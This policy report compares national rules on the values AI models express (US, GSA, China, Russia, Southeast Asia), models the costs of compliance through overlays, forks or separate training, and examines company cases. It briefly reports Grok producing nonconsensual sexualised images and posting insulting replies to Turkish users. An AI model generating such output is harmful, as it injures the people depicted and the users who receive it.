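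The principles then become terms of the contract. If a vendor breaks them and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems. Agencies also do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, although they should still check those models.

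These rules cover pretraining, but mostly through questions about it. The order requires the budget office to allow for technical limitations and to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. It also discourages agencies from demanding model weights. A vendor could therefore probably comply without retraining its model, by writing a neutral system prompt for its government customers and showing it to them. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

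The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has proposed stricter terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have banned foreign AI systems and components from the contracts it covered. It would also have prohibited models from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply with the rule on refusals, so GSA evidently expected them to change the software around it.

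After industry protests, GSA published a new version on June 17 and took comments until August 3. It dropped the rule on refusals and the reference to DEI, and replaced the ban on foreign systems with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that American companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the new version also gives contractors a written warning and a chance to fix problems before termination.

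GSA tightened its neutrality terms, however. The March draft would have required only "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, but the June version would make contractors ensure compliance. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the June version also lists ways ideological content might enter a model's answers, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions and the documents a model consults. A neutral standing instruction might no longer be enough if an official traced a slant to the training data.

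GSA would also run its own automated tests without warning and keep the questions secret unless it took action against a contractor for bias. Unlike a Russian developer, a vendor couldn't train its model on the questions, but it also couldn't know in advance what the government considered neutral.

### Southeast Asia and the Bangkok Declaration

Other governments have expressed similar wishes in much vaguer terms. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted the Bangkok Declaration at the AI for Developing Countries Forum. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes it as a commitment to AI sovereignty, meaning that countries need to own the creation of models so that the models reflect their "languages, cultures, and values". This wording makes values a reason to build models but sets no requirements for what foreign models say.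 Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 also emphasises sovereignty over data, infrastructure and models, which need not involve values.

Three governments in the region have meanwhile changed what a foreign model does. In late December 2025, Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, gained a feature that let users create sexualised images of women and children without consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks, and lifted the ban after xAI restricted its image generation. They got this result without a detailed standard or a national model. But many governments object to such images, so xAI had little reason to keep the feature anywhere. A company would have more reason to limit a change to one country if only that country demanded it.

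In the European Union, the duties on companies that modify models, which a later section examines, mainly concern documentation and risk.

### Whether any two mandates contradict each other

The table sets these rules beside China's.

| Country or text | Whom the rule binds | Which stage it reaches | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of services to the public on the mainland | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, the model's output, the app | Binding measures, plus a recommended standard that supports filing |
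| Russia | Russian developers that want sovereign or national status | The origin and control of the weights, and answers through the API | Signed act; the values check is still a draft |
| United States, order and memo | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their vendors | Output, with possible questions about every earlier stage | Binding on agencies; the memo expires in December 2027 unless extended |
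| United States, GSA clause | Contractors whose models process government data | Training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions, documents consulted | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Bangkok Declaration | No developer | The creation of models, in general terms | Political declaration |

Two governments can demand opposite answers without forcing a company to make two models. Suppose South Korea required every chatbot to call the island territory Dokdo Korean, and Japan required the same chatbots to call it Japanese. A company could use the same weights in both countries with a different standing instruction in each. This approach would cause problems only if one of the governments tested the model without its instructions, dictated the training data, or required its own answer for users abroad. None of the rules in the table covers answers to users abroad. China's standard does restrict training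 data, and its tests may not account for standing instructions.

The American and Chinese rules therefore come closest to contradicting each other. A Chinese tester expects the model to refuse some questions about separatism and the national image, while an American agency that asks about the same subjects is entitled to a truthful answer. A developer might train a single model to do both, depending on which country its standing instruction names. If Chinese officials insisted on testing the model without instructions, the developer could make refusal the default and use the American instruction to turn it off.

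An American agency could still object to that arrangement, because the executive order concerns how a developer made the model as well as the model's output. An official might reject weights that contain Chinese restrictions even if American users never encounter them. Under GSA's proposed clause, the vendor would also have to report, within 30 days of winning the contract, any change it made to comply with foreign rules.

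Rules on training data are harder to reconcile. China's limit on illegal and unhealthy content in each source may force a developer to leave out much criticism of the Chinese government. GSA's clause treats selecting training data as one way to slant a model towards a dogma. On a strict reading of both, China requires a selection of data that the United States forbids. An overlay could let the model look up the missing facts on the web, but it couldn't change how the developer chose the pretraining text.

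This contradiction depends on several decisions that officials may never make. Chinese regulators would have to enforce the data limits on pretraining, GSA would have to adopt its June wording, and a contracting officer would have to regard the Chinese selection as manipulation. The vendor could argue that it had disclosed the selection, as the order allows under the neutrality principle, but disclosure would not excuse a false answer. A company can also avoid the problem by selling the American government a different model from the one it offers in China.

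The Chinese and American rules on discrimination conflict less than they might seem to. The Chinese standard lists discrimination as a risk, while the American order opposes DEI. But a model can avoid both insulting ethnic groups and changing the race of historical figures, and neither government's rules require it to do either.

Ownership is the main obstacle to one model serving both Russia and the United States. Russia plans to judge answers through the API, so the same model could meet Russia's values requirement under one standing instruction and the American neutrality requirement under another. But only a Russian-controlled company can develop a sovereign model, while GSA wants contractors to prefer models from American companies free of foreign control. The ban in the March draft would have made these conditions incompatible. The June wording makes it theoretically possible to meet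 both, but few contractors would try. An American open-weight model could still serve both countries indirectly, if a US agency bought the original and a Russian company made a national fork of it.

Russia and China have not issued rules that clearly contradict each other, and Russian companies already build on Chinese weights. The Russian check would not examine pretraining data, so anything Alibaba left out of Qwen to satisfy Chinese regulators would not by itself disqualify a Russian model built on Qwen. The two governments may still want different answers about particular borders, wars or historical events. Developers can check for such conflicts once Russia publishes its tasks and reference answers.

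## What costs and the history of internet platforms predict

A company that can satisfy a country's rules still has to decide whether doing so is worth the expense. The three ways of complying differ so much in cost that rough figures are enough to compare them.

### What each path costs

By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. It found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of development costs, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy a much smaller share.

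Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A developer that already sells a global model has done most of this work, so a separate national model would mainly cost it another final run.

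Companies that trail the frontier spend far less. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for roughly $32 million of MiniMax's total and $27 million of Z.ai's. In theory, followers can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to confirm this.

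Retraining an existing model costs even less. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, and the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments. Those omitted costs matter more for a national fork, because people have to write sample answers, check them with local experts and test whether the retrained model has lost any abilities or safeguards.

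Filters add to the computing needed for every answer. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that its filters to block help with weapons increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7 percent. A year later, it described a version that added only about 1 percent. Political filters could use the same technique, though someone would have to keep them up to date.

### A model of the developer's choice

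For each country, a developer can compare the yearly profit from each path:

profit = m × R − C

R is the yearly revenue from the country, m is the share of that revenue left after paying for the computing used to answer users, and C is the yearly cost of the national version. Withdrawal has no revenue or cost. The cost of the global model doesn't appear because the company pays it either way.

For m, the example uses 0.4, the gross margin that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic in 2025. The other costs are round assumptions:

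- An overlay costs $2 million a year in staff, plus 1 percent of the computing bill for answering users.
- A vendor-held fork costs $5 million per release of the global model, with four releases a year, and also needs the overlay.
- A separately trained model costs $500 million a year, for one frontier run, and also needs the overlay.

South Korean data can be used to estimate revenue in a small rich state. ChatGPT had 18.76 million monthly users there in October (Nam, 2026, *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea*). About one in four respondents to a survey paid for generative AI, and those who paid spent about 36,000 won a month (Edaily, 2026, *생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'*). If the same share of ChatGPT's users paid the same amount, they would spend about two trillion won a year on AI services, or $1.4 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar.

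OpenAI would get only part of that. *앤트로픽, 韓 AI 유료 시장서 두각…카드 결제액 오픈AI 1.5배* (이, 2026) reports that card payments to Anthropic in Korea are 1.5 times those to OpenAI. If the two companies shared all the spending, OpenAI's 40 percent would be about $580 million. This is probably too high, since other companies also have customers and survey respondents may be unusually keen on AI. A country of five million people with the same habits would bring OpenAI about a tenth as much, so the example uses $50 million.

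India is a useful guide to the large market. It has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but OpenAI's head there says it is a challenge to turn them into paying subscribers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). If 200 million people used a chatbot and 5 percent of them paid $60 a year, revenue would be $600 million. That is about the same as the Korean estimate, even though this market would have over ten times as many users.

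A foreign company earns nothing in a market that bans its services, but it might prepare for the ban to end. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI was earning over $40 billion a year in August. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and would be $68 billion a year at that rate. A tenth of the two companies' total is about $11 billion a year, and a foreign company that won just under 5 percent of that would earn $500 million a year.

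The table gives the resulting yearly profit or loss in millions of dollars, provided that the regulator accepts the path.

| Path | Small rich state (revenue 50) | Large market (revenue 600) | Ban in force (revenue 0) | Ban lifted (revenue 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | 18 | 234 | −2 | 195 |
| Vendor-held fork | −2 | 214 | −22 | 175 |
| Separately trained model | −482 | −266 | −502 | −305 |
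| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overlay is the cheapest way to comply in a market of any size, so a larger market alone gives a developer no reason to make a fork. The developer needs a fork only if the regulator rejects an overlay or if customers would pay noticeably more for a retrained model. Revenue determines whether the developer complies with the regulator's rules or leaves the market.

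Under these assumptions, an overlay pays for itself once revenue reaches about $5 million a year, a fork at about $56 million and a separate model at about $1.3 billion. Few countries bring in $1.3 billion a year for one company. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share still holds, Anthropic's foreign revenue is now about $23 billion a year. That is enough for at most 17 countries to reach $1.3 billion each, and the real number is surely much smaller.

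While a ban is in force, a company cannot enter the market by changing its model's answers. Maintaining a fork in the hope of entering later would cost $22 million a year, and the company would make a profit of $175 million if the ban ended. This is worthwhile only if the company sees at least a one-in-nine chance of admission in a given year.

### Which assumptions change the answer

Whether the small state's fork is profitable depends on how often the developer has to redo it. With four releases a year the fork loses about $2 million, with three it makes almost $3 million, and with one it makes almost $13 million. A developer could therefore keep the fork profitable by updating it only once a year. People in that country would then use an older model than everyone else, and might wait months for improvements to its safeguards.

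Money alone would not stop a large developer from redoing a fork. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and $20 million is 0.04 percent of that. Engineers who could retrain and test dozens of national forks are scarcer than money, and each fork could delay a release. But later forks should cost less than the first because the company can reuse its tools, and a government that wants a fork badly enough can pay for it.

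Cheaper training would let the company comply with strict rules on pretraining data instead of leaving the country, but it still wouldn't train a separate model unless rules required it. If a separate frontier run cost $50 million instead of $500 million, it would pay for itself at about $132 million in revenue. In the large market it would make $184 million a year, which is still less than the fork would make.

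*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. This is the price of using a model, not of training one, and the best models keep improving. Separate training is spreading fastest among models some distance behind the frontier. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 calculations in training. On current trends, Epoch expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A state that would accept a model a few years behind the frontier could soon have its own, though its citizens might prefer a better foreign one.

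A shortage of chips makes withdrawing from a country more attractive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing it bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A company short of chips can use those that served one country to serve customers elsewhere, so it loses less by leaving than the table indicates.

A local company may have reason to make a national version even when the original vendor does not. It can start from an open-weight model without paying for the original training, and it can count on customers or a government that want a national product. By this reasoning, independent forks should be common even in countries too small for a vendor to maintain its own national version, while national models trained from scratch should be rare unless a state requires or pays for them.

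### Google's departure from mainland China

The model leaves out what a company loses elsewhere by complying, which can outweigh the revenue. Google opened a search site for mainland China in January 2006. The site was an overlay on a shared index. It removed results the government objected to and told users when it had done so. In January 2010, Google disclosed a cyberattack from China whose targets included the email accounts of human rights activists, and announced that it would no longer censor results. In March, it redirected mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

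The overlay took little engineering work, and Chinese officials had accepted it for four years. Someone considering only costs and revenue would have predicted that Google would stay. The market still attracted Google after it decided to leave. In 2018, journalists revealed that Google was building a censored search app for China, known internally as Dragonfly. Employees protested, and Google told American senators in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

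An AI developer could face the same pressure from staff, customers and politicians at home. The American budget office's memo adds to that pressure because agencies may now ask vendors whether they changed a model to comply with foreign rules.

The comparison with internet platforms fails once a company has released its model's weights. When Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China, local rivals such as Baidu had to offer their own. If Meta withdrew all its services from a country, companies there could still retrain the copies of Llama they had already downloaded. A country can therefore end up with an independent fork of an open-weight model after the developer withdraws.

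### Posts hidden in one country

Social media companies found a compromise between applying a government's rules worldwide and leaving the country. In January 2012, Twitter announced that it could hide a post or account in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. It first did so that October, when it hid a banned neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany. Google Maps similarly changes the names of disputed places depending on the user's country. The islands in the earlier Korean example appear as Dokdo in South Korea, Takeshima in Japan and Liancourt Rocks elsewhere.

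This precedent is evidence for overlays, and it applies best to questions with a fixed official answer. A developer can write a standing instruction about Dokdo as easily as a map company can change a label.

It fits broader bans poorly. A court can order Twitter to hide a particular post because the post already exists and has an address. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the order has to describe a whole category of answers, and any filter that enforces it will miss some banned answers and block some harmless ones. Outsiders also find it harder to see what a government has suppressed. Twitter could publish the orders it received and name the posts concerned, but there is no such list of the answers a model never wrote.

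Filtering by country also depends on knowing where the user is. Twitter hides posts based on where the reader appears to be, but nobody makes that check for a downloaded model.

### When one market's rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for the way European Union rules become global standards without a treaty. In Bradford's account, this happens when a large market has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, when the people it protects can't easily move elsewhere, and when companies find it cheaper to make one product than several.

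Apple responded differently to two EU laws because of that last condition. It put USB-C charging ports on new iPhones worldwide in 2023 after the EU required them on phones, because making two versions of the hardware would have been wasteful. In 2024 it allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU, as another law required, but not in the United States, since software can check where a customer lives.

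Pretraining is more like the charging port and overlays are more like the app stores, so a strict rule on training data could spread further than an equally strict rule on output. If the EU required developers to leave a certain kind of personal data out of pretraining, many would probably leave it out of their global models, because few customers elsewhere would miss it.

Value mandates are different because customers in other countries may object. An American developer that applied China's limits on training data to its global model would make the product worse for all its other customers. One country's values can become the global default only if other countries share them or barely notice them. The ban on Grok's sexualised images met that condition, but a rule about Taiwan's status would not.

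Chinese open-weight models come closest to an exception, because their developers save money by releasing the same restricted weights at home and abroad. At the assumed $20 million a year, a second, unrestricted set would cost about 14 percent of MiniMax's research computing budget. Foreign users who get the weights for free also put little financial pressure on developers to offer one.

Yew and colleagues compare sellers of "sovereign" AI to the British and American oil companies that obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East through concession agreements. The host states eventually nationalised their oil, which they could do because it lay under their territory. A state could likewise seize a data centre that runs a vendor-held fork, but it would not receive the developer's next release. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because oil exists only in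 certain places while companies present AI as something any country can grow.

### Forecasts of fragmentation and of a shared base

Gartner (2026), a technology consultancy, predicts that 35 percent of countries will be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5 percent. Its analyst Gaurav Gupta points to governments investing in alternatives to closed American models. According to IT-Online, Gupta also believes that decision makers now put local values, rules and users' expectations ahead of the size of a platform's training data. Cost could be a major hurdle, according to ITPro's *EU businesses will flock to ‘region-specific’ AI platforms by 2027*.

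The forecast comes from Gartner, a consultancy, and covers platforms, which include data centres and other infrastructure as well as models. A country could be locked into a regional platform that runs a lightly retrained copy of Llama, so the number of separately trained models may hardly change even if Gartner is right.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, expects frontier development to stay concentrated in a few countries and companies. Its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) argues that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow, and impossible for most countries. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, and only 32 countries have AI-specific data centres. The institute advises most governments to secure access to the best foreign models and build smaller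 ones for local needs, partly from open weights. It also describes "compliance wrappers", technical and legal safeguards that adapt a global system to local law, but warns that they can give an appearance of control while deepening dependence. The institute has its own interest in the matter because it has received large donations from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells computing capacity to governments.

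The data on computing support the institute's view of the frontier. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. But a shortage of chips does little to prevent forks, which need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does. Gartner and the institute could both be right if many countries adopt national platforms and most of those platforms run on American or Chinese base models. Gartner's forecast can be tested soon, but anyone who tests it will have to decide whether a national platform built on Llama or Qwen counts as separate.

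## How global AI companies adapt their models to countries

If cost were the only consideration, a company would use overlays wherever regulators accepted them and make a fork only when a government required or paid for one. OpenAI's reported plans for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) fit this pattern. The public would keep ordinary ChatGPT, with notices where local law restricts an answer, and the government would get its own fine-tuned version. OpenAI has also published limits on what it will change for a country, so readers can compare its promises with what a government reportedly wants.

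### OpenAI's limits on localisation

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI planned ten projects for the first phase, in coordination with the US government. It did not specify whether adapting ChatGPT to a country's culture would include adapting it to the government's politics.

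OpenAI's policy *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) allows local versions of ChatGPT and its other direct-to-consumer products to speak differently, but promises the same facts with the same balance. If a law forces ChatGPT to omit something, each affected reply must say what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

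Suppose again that a user asks what a banned movement wanted and why the government banned it. Under this policy, ChatGPT could reply in the local dialect and in a formal tone. If the law prohibited quoting the movement's manifesto, ChatGPT could leave the quotation out but would have to tell the user. It could not present the government's reasons as the full explanation. A government may dislike the notice almost as much as the manifesto, because readers who see it learn that there is something to look for. But Chinese officials tolerated similar notices on Google's censored search site for four years.

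The promises build on the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Developers and users can explicitly override most other rules. Guidelines have the least authority, and context alone can override them.

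In consumer products, localisation may not override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy repeats this promise without the exception, although its section on notices assumes that laws will sometimes require omissions. The difference matters when a law requires a chatbot to say something rather than leave it out. If South Korea required chatbots to describe Dokdo as Korean territory, the exception would seem to let ChatGPT comply, and the February policy would then require it to label the statement as an addition.

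OpenAI's rule "No topic is off limits" looks important to a censor, but it is only a guideline, so the company's promise about localisation doesn't protect it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about Tiananmen Square. The model breaks the rule if it refuses to answer or blandly describes the square as a symbol of unity and pride. Stronger rules, including those on objectivity and on misleading people by withholding important facts, forbid much of the same behaviour, but a government could argue that an open refusal doesn't mislead anyone.

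### Whether the October 2026 Model Spec keeps the promises

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The promises about consumer products are in a section called "red-line principles". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found those principles unchanged and the levels of authority much the same. Objectivity also remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not assume they want one. The main commitments and the exception for legal compliance therefore appear to have survived.

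Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains what root rules are for. This change could help governments. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule, so the effect depends largely on which country's laws OpenAI considers applicable to a given user.

The detailed promise about notices is less secure because it comes from the February policy. The 2025 Spec commits OpenAI only to "further transparency" when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example because of local laws, so OpenAI could make the notices vaguer or less frequent without revising the Spec.

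The company also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's March post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), gives some reasons. Training can lag behind the text and can teach unintended behaviour. The Spec also describes only the model, while the whole product includes monitoring and other software. In the same post, OpenAI pledged never to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. This pledge rules out the easiest way to give a consumer chatbot a government's opinions. It doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the February policy covers localisation by any method.

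### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, the news outlet Semafor reported that the company was adapting ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). Its partner is G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the UAE government's own use.

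One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is a single anonymous account of what the UAE wanted while the two sides were still working out the details, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. There is better support for the expectation that the model would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content, since Semafor attributes the general plan to several people.

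Semafor writes that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets, because the cost would be prohibitive, and instead "adds new layers to the model using post-training techniques". Retraining here evidently means pretraining from scratch. The "layers" could be small sets of extra weights attached to the original network, a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper, or the word could loosely describe another round of training. Either way, the government's version is a fork held by OpenAI.

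Going by Semafor's description, the public version is an overlay. OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when a restriction applies. Semafor gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. Refusing to answer would be harsher than the February policy suggests, since that policy describes a reply with some information missing.

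The promises differ between the two kinds of product, as the table shows.

| Promise | ChatGPT for consumers | A version for a government or company |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution or mass surveillance, and no large-scale manipulation | Applies | Applies |
| Localisation does not change the balance of facts | Applies, with an exception for legal compliance | OpenAI encourages it but does not require it |
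| Users learn about omissions | Applies | OpenAI encourages it but does not require it |

A government chatbot that took the monarchy's side would therefore be compatible with most of OpenAI's promises. In a similar example in the 2025 Spec, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction, and says it generally gives developers broad latitude of this kind. Its safeguard is that people can always use ordinary ChatGPT for a transparent experience.

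The government's version raises different concerns depending on who uses it. An official who asks it to draft a minister's speech knows it is the government's chatbot and probably wants the government's position. A citizen who asks the same model about an arrest or a protest through a public-service app may take the answer as neutral. OpenAI's red lines forbid using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". A slanted app for the whole population could violate these rules, but they don't specify how slanted it would have to be.

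The UAE has since extended its work with OpenAI. OpenAI's earlier announcement of a data centre project, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, had promised that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. In November 2026, the emirate of Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI after its crown prince met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists four agreements, covering government services, energy, investment and education. Abu Dhabi also launched a programme to make government rules machine-readable. In its first pilot, AI helps check food import applications, and officials make the final decisions.

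According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership began in early 2026. Semafor's report appeared at about the same time, so the projects may be connected. But Semafor described a version for the country's government, while these agreements are with one emirate, and checking a food import application doesn't require a model with a political line. It is unclear whether OpenAI finished the G42 version, made it part of the Abu Dhabi work or dropped it.

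### Estonia's chatbot for students

OpenAI's other named pilot concerns education, not political speech. The February policy describes a localised ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the country's curricula and teaching methods. Estonia was already trying to bring AI into schools through its national AI Leap programme. According to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the country gave nearly 20,000 tenth and eleventh graders free access to ChatGPT. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes the tool that upper secondary schools tested as a ChatGPT that asks questions.

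A developer could get that behaviour with an overlay, by giving the model a standing instruction to respond to homework problems with a question and having the app supply the relevant part of the curriculum as a document. The public descriptions fit this setup, but they also fit a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of good tutoring, in which case Estonia has a vendor-held fork.

Schools have been more enthusiastic than students. The programme began expanding to vocational schools in September 2026, and its director, Ivo Visak, knew of no vocational school that had not asked to join, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). But students rated their satisfaction with the programme's learning app, ITI, at only 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November. The app's net promoter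 score, the percentage of users who would recommend it minus the percentage who are critical of it, was −27.5. Only 182 students gave a satisfaction rating, so the result may not represent the rest.

The ratings don't show what students disliked. They may have found a chatbot that answers with a question less convenient than ordinary ChatGPT, which they can open in another tab. A politically restricted version could lose users in the same way. Albergotti points out that people in countries with strict censorship may switch to open-weight chatbots that run on their own devices without restrictions.

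The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics independently analysed the risks of Estonia's programme and its app, and AI Leap published an overview of the analysis. OpenAI's November report recommends that governments arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. The report acknowledges that usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it contains no measurements of what students learned.

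### Apple's local partner in China

Apple can't offer the same AI features in mainland China as elsewhere, because it relies partly on American companies whose services are unavailable there. Outside China, its devices can pass some questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple chose Alibaba as its AI partner for China, as Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025.

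Bloomberg reported that month that Apple planned to run its own models on iPhones in China and use Alibaba's software to filter and adjust the output to meet official requirements. That plan would add a Chinese layer to a shared model. Alibaba's role now seems bigger, since its own models have clearance for use in Apple Intelligence. If those models generate the answers, Apple has replaced its model in China with one that a Chinese company trained separately.

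Apple could also be doing both, using its own small model to summarise messages on the phone and Alibaba's larger one to answer general questions. The same user might then be using American weights for one feature and Chinese weights for another. The regulator's list of approved services doesn't show which arrangement Apple uses, because it doesn't identify the weights behind each service.

### Versions for the US government

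American companies have also made special versions of their products for their own government. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. It offered GPT-4o, the same model that business customers used. The changes were to security and data storage, so ChatGPT Gov is not a national version in this report's sense.

Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025, is probably a vendor-held fork. Anthropic described it as a custom set of models for national security agencies that work with classified information. The models refuse less often when given classified material, and they are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages that matter to those agencies. A standing instruction alone could explain the fewer refusals, but improving a model's ability in a language usually requires training.

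Neither product can be a response to the American value mandate, because the executive order on "woke AI" came later, in July 2025. Claude Gov is still evidence that a vendor will adapt a model's refusals for a government that is an important enough customer. Unlike Chinese censorship, this adaptation makes the model more willing to help.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can supply a model that refuses fewer requests and still limit its use by contract. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant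 to protect the military from compromised suppliers.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, but on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. As of mid-April, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts while the cases continued, but other agencies could use the company's models.

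OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It described limits similar to Anthropic's and said it would enforce them partly by running the models only in the cloud, keeping its safety filters in place and involving its security-cleared staff. These contractual terms and overlays depend on OpenAI continuing to operate the service, and they would have little effect if the Pentagon had its own copy of the weights.

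The dispute was about what the government could do with a model, not which opinions the model should express. But these issues can overlap when a vendor has trained its usage limits into the weights. If a model refuses to help analyse surveillance data, a new contract won't make it comply, so the customer needs a fork or a different model. Officials seem to have recognised this, since GSA's March draft would have banned such refusals.

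The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, so it could exclude the company. A small country that made the same demand would have less leverage because the vendor would lose little revenue by leaving.

### Turkey's block on Grok's answers

Governments that can't negotiate a national version can still block what a chatbot publishes. In July 2025, Grok posted replies to Turkish users on X that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. An Ankara court ordered the offending content blocked but did not ban Grok as a whole, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The order covered about 50 posts, according to Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law.

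Turkey could target individual Grok replies because they were public, so X could hide each one from Turkish users like any other post. A court could not have restricted answers in private ChatGPT conversations this way.

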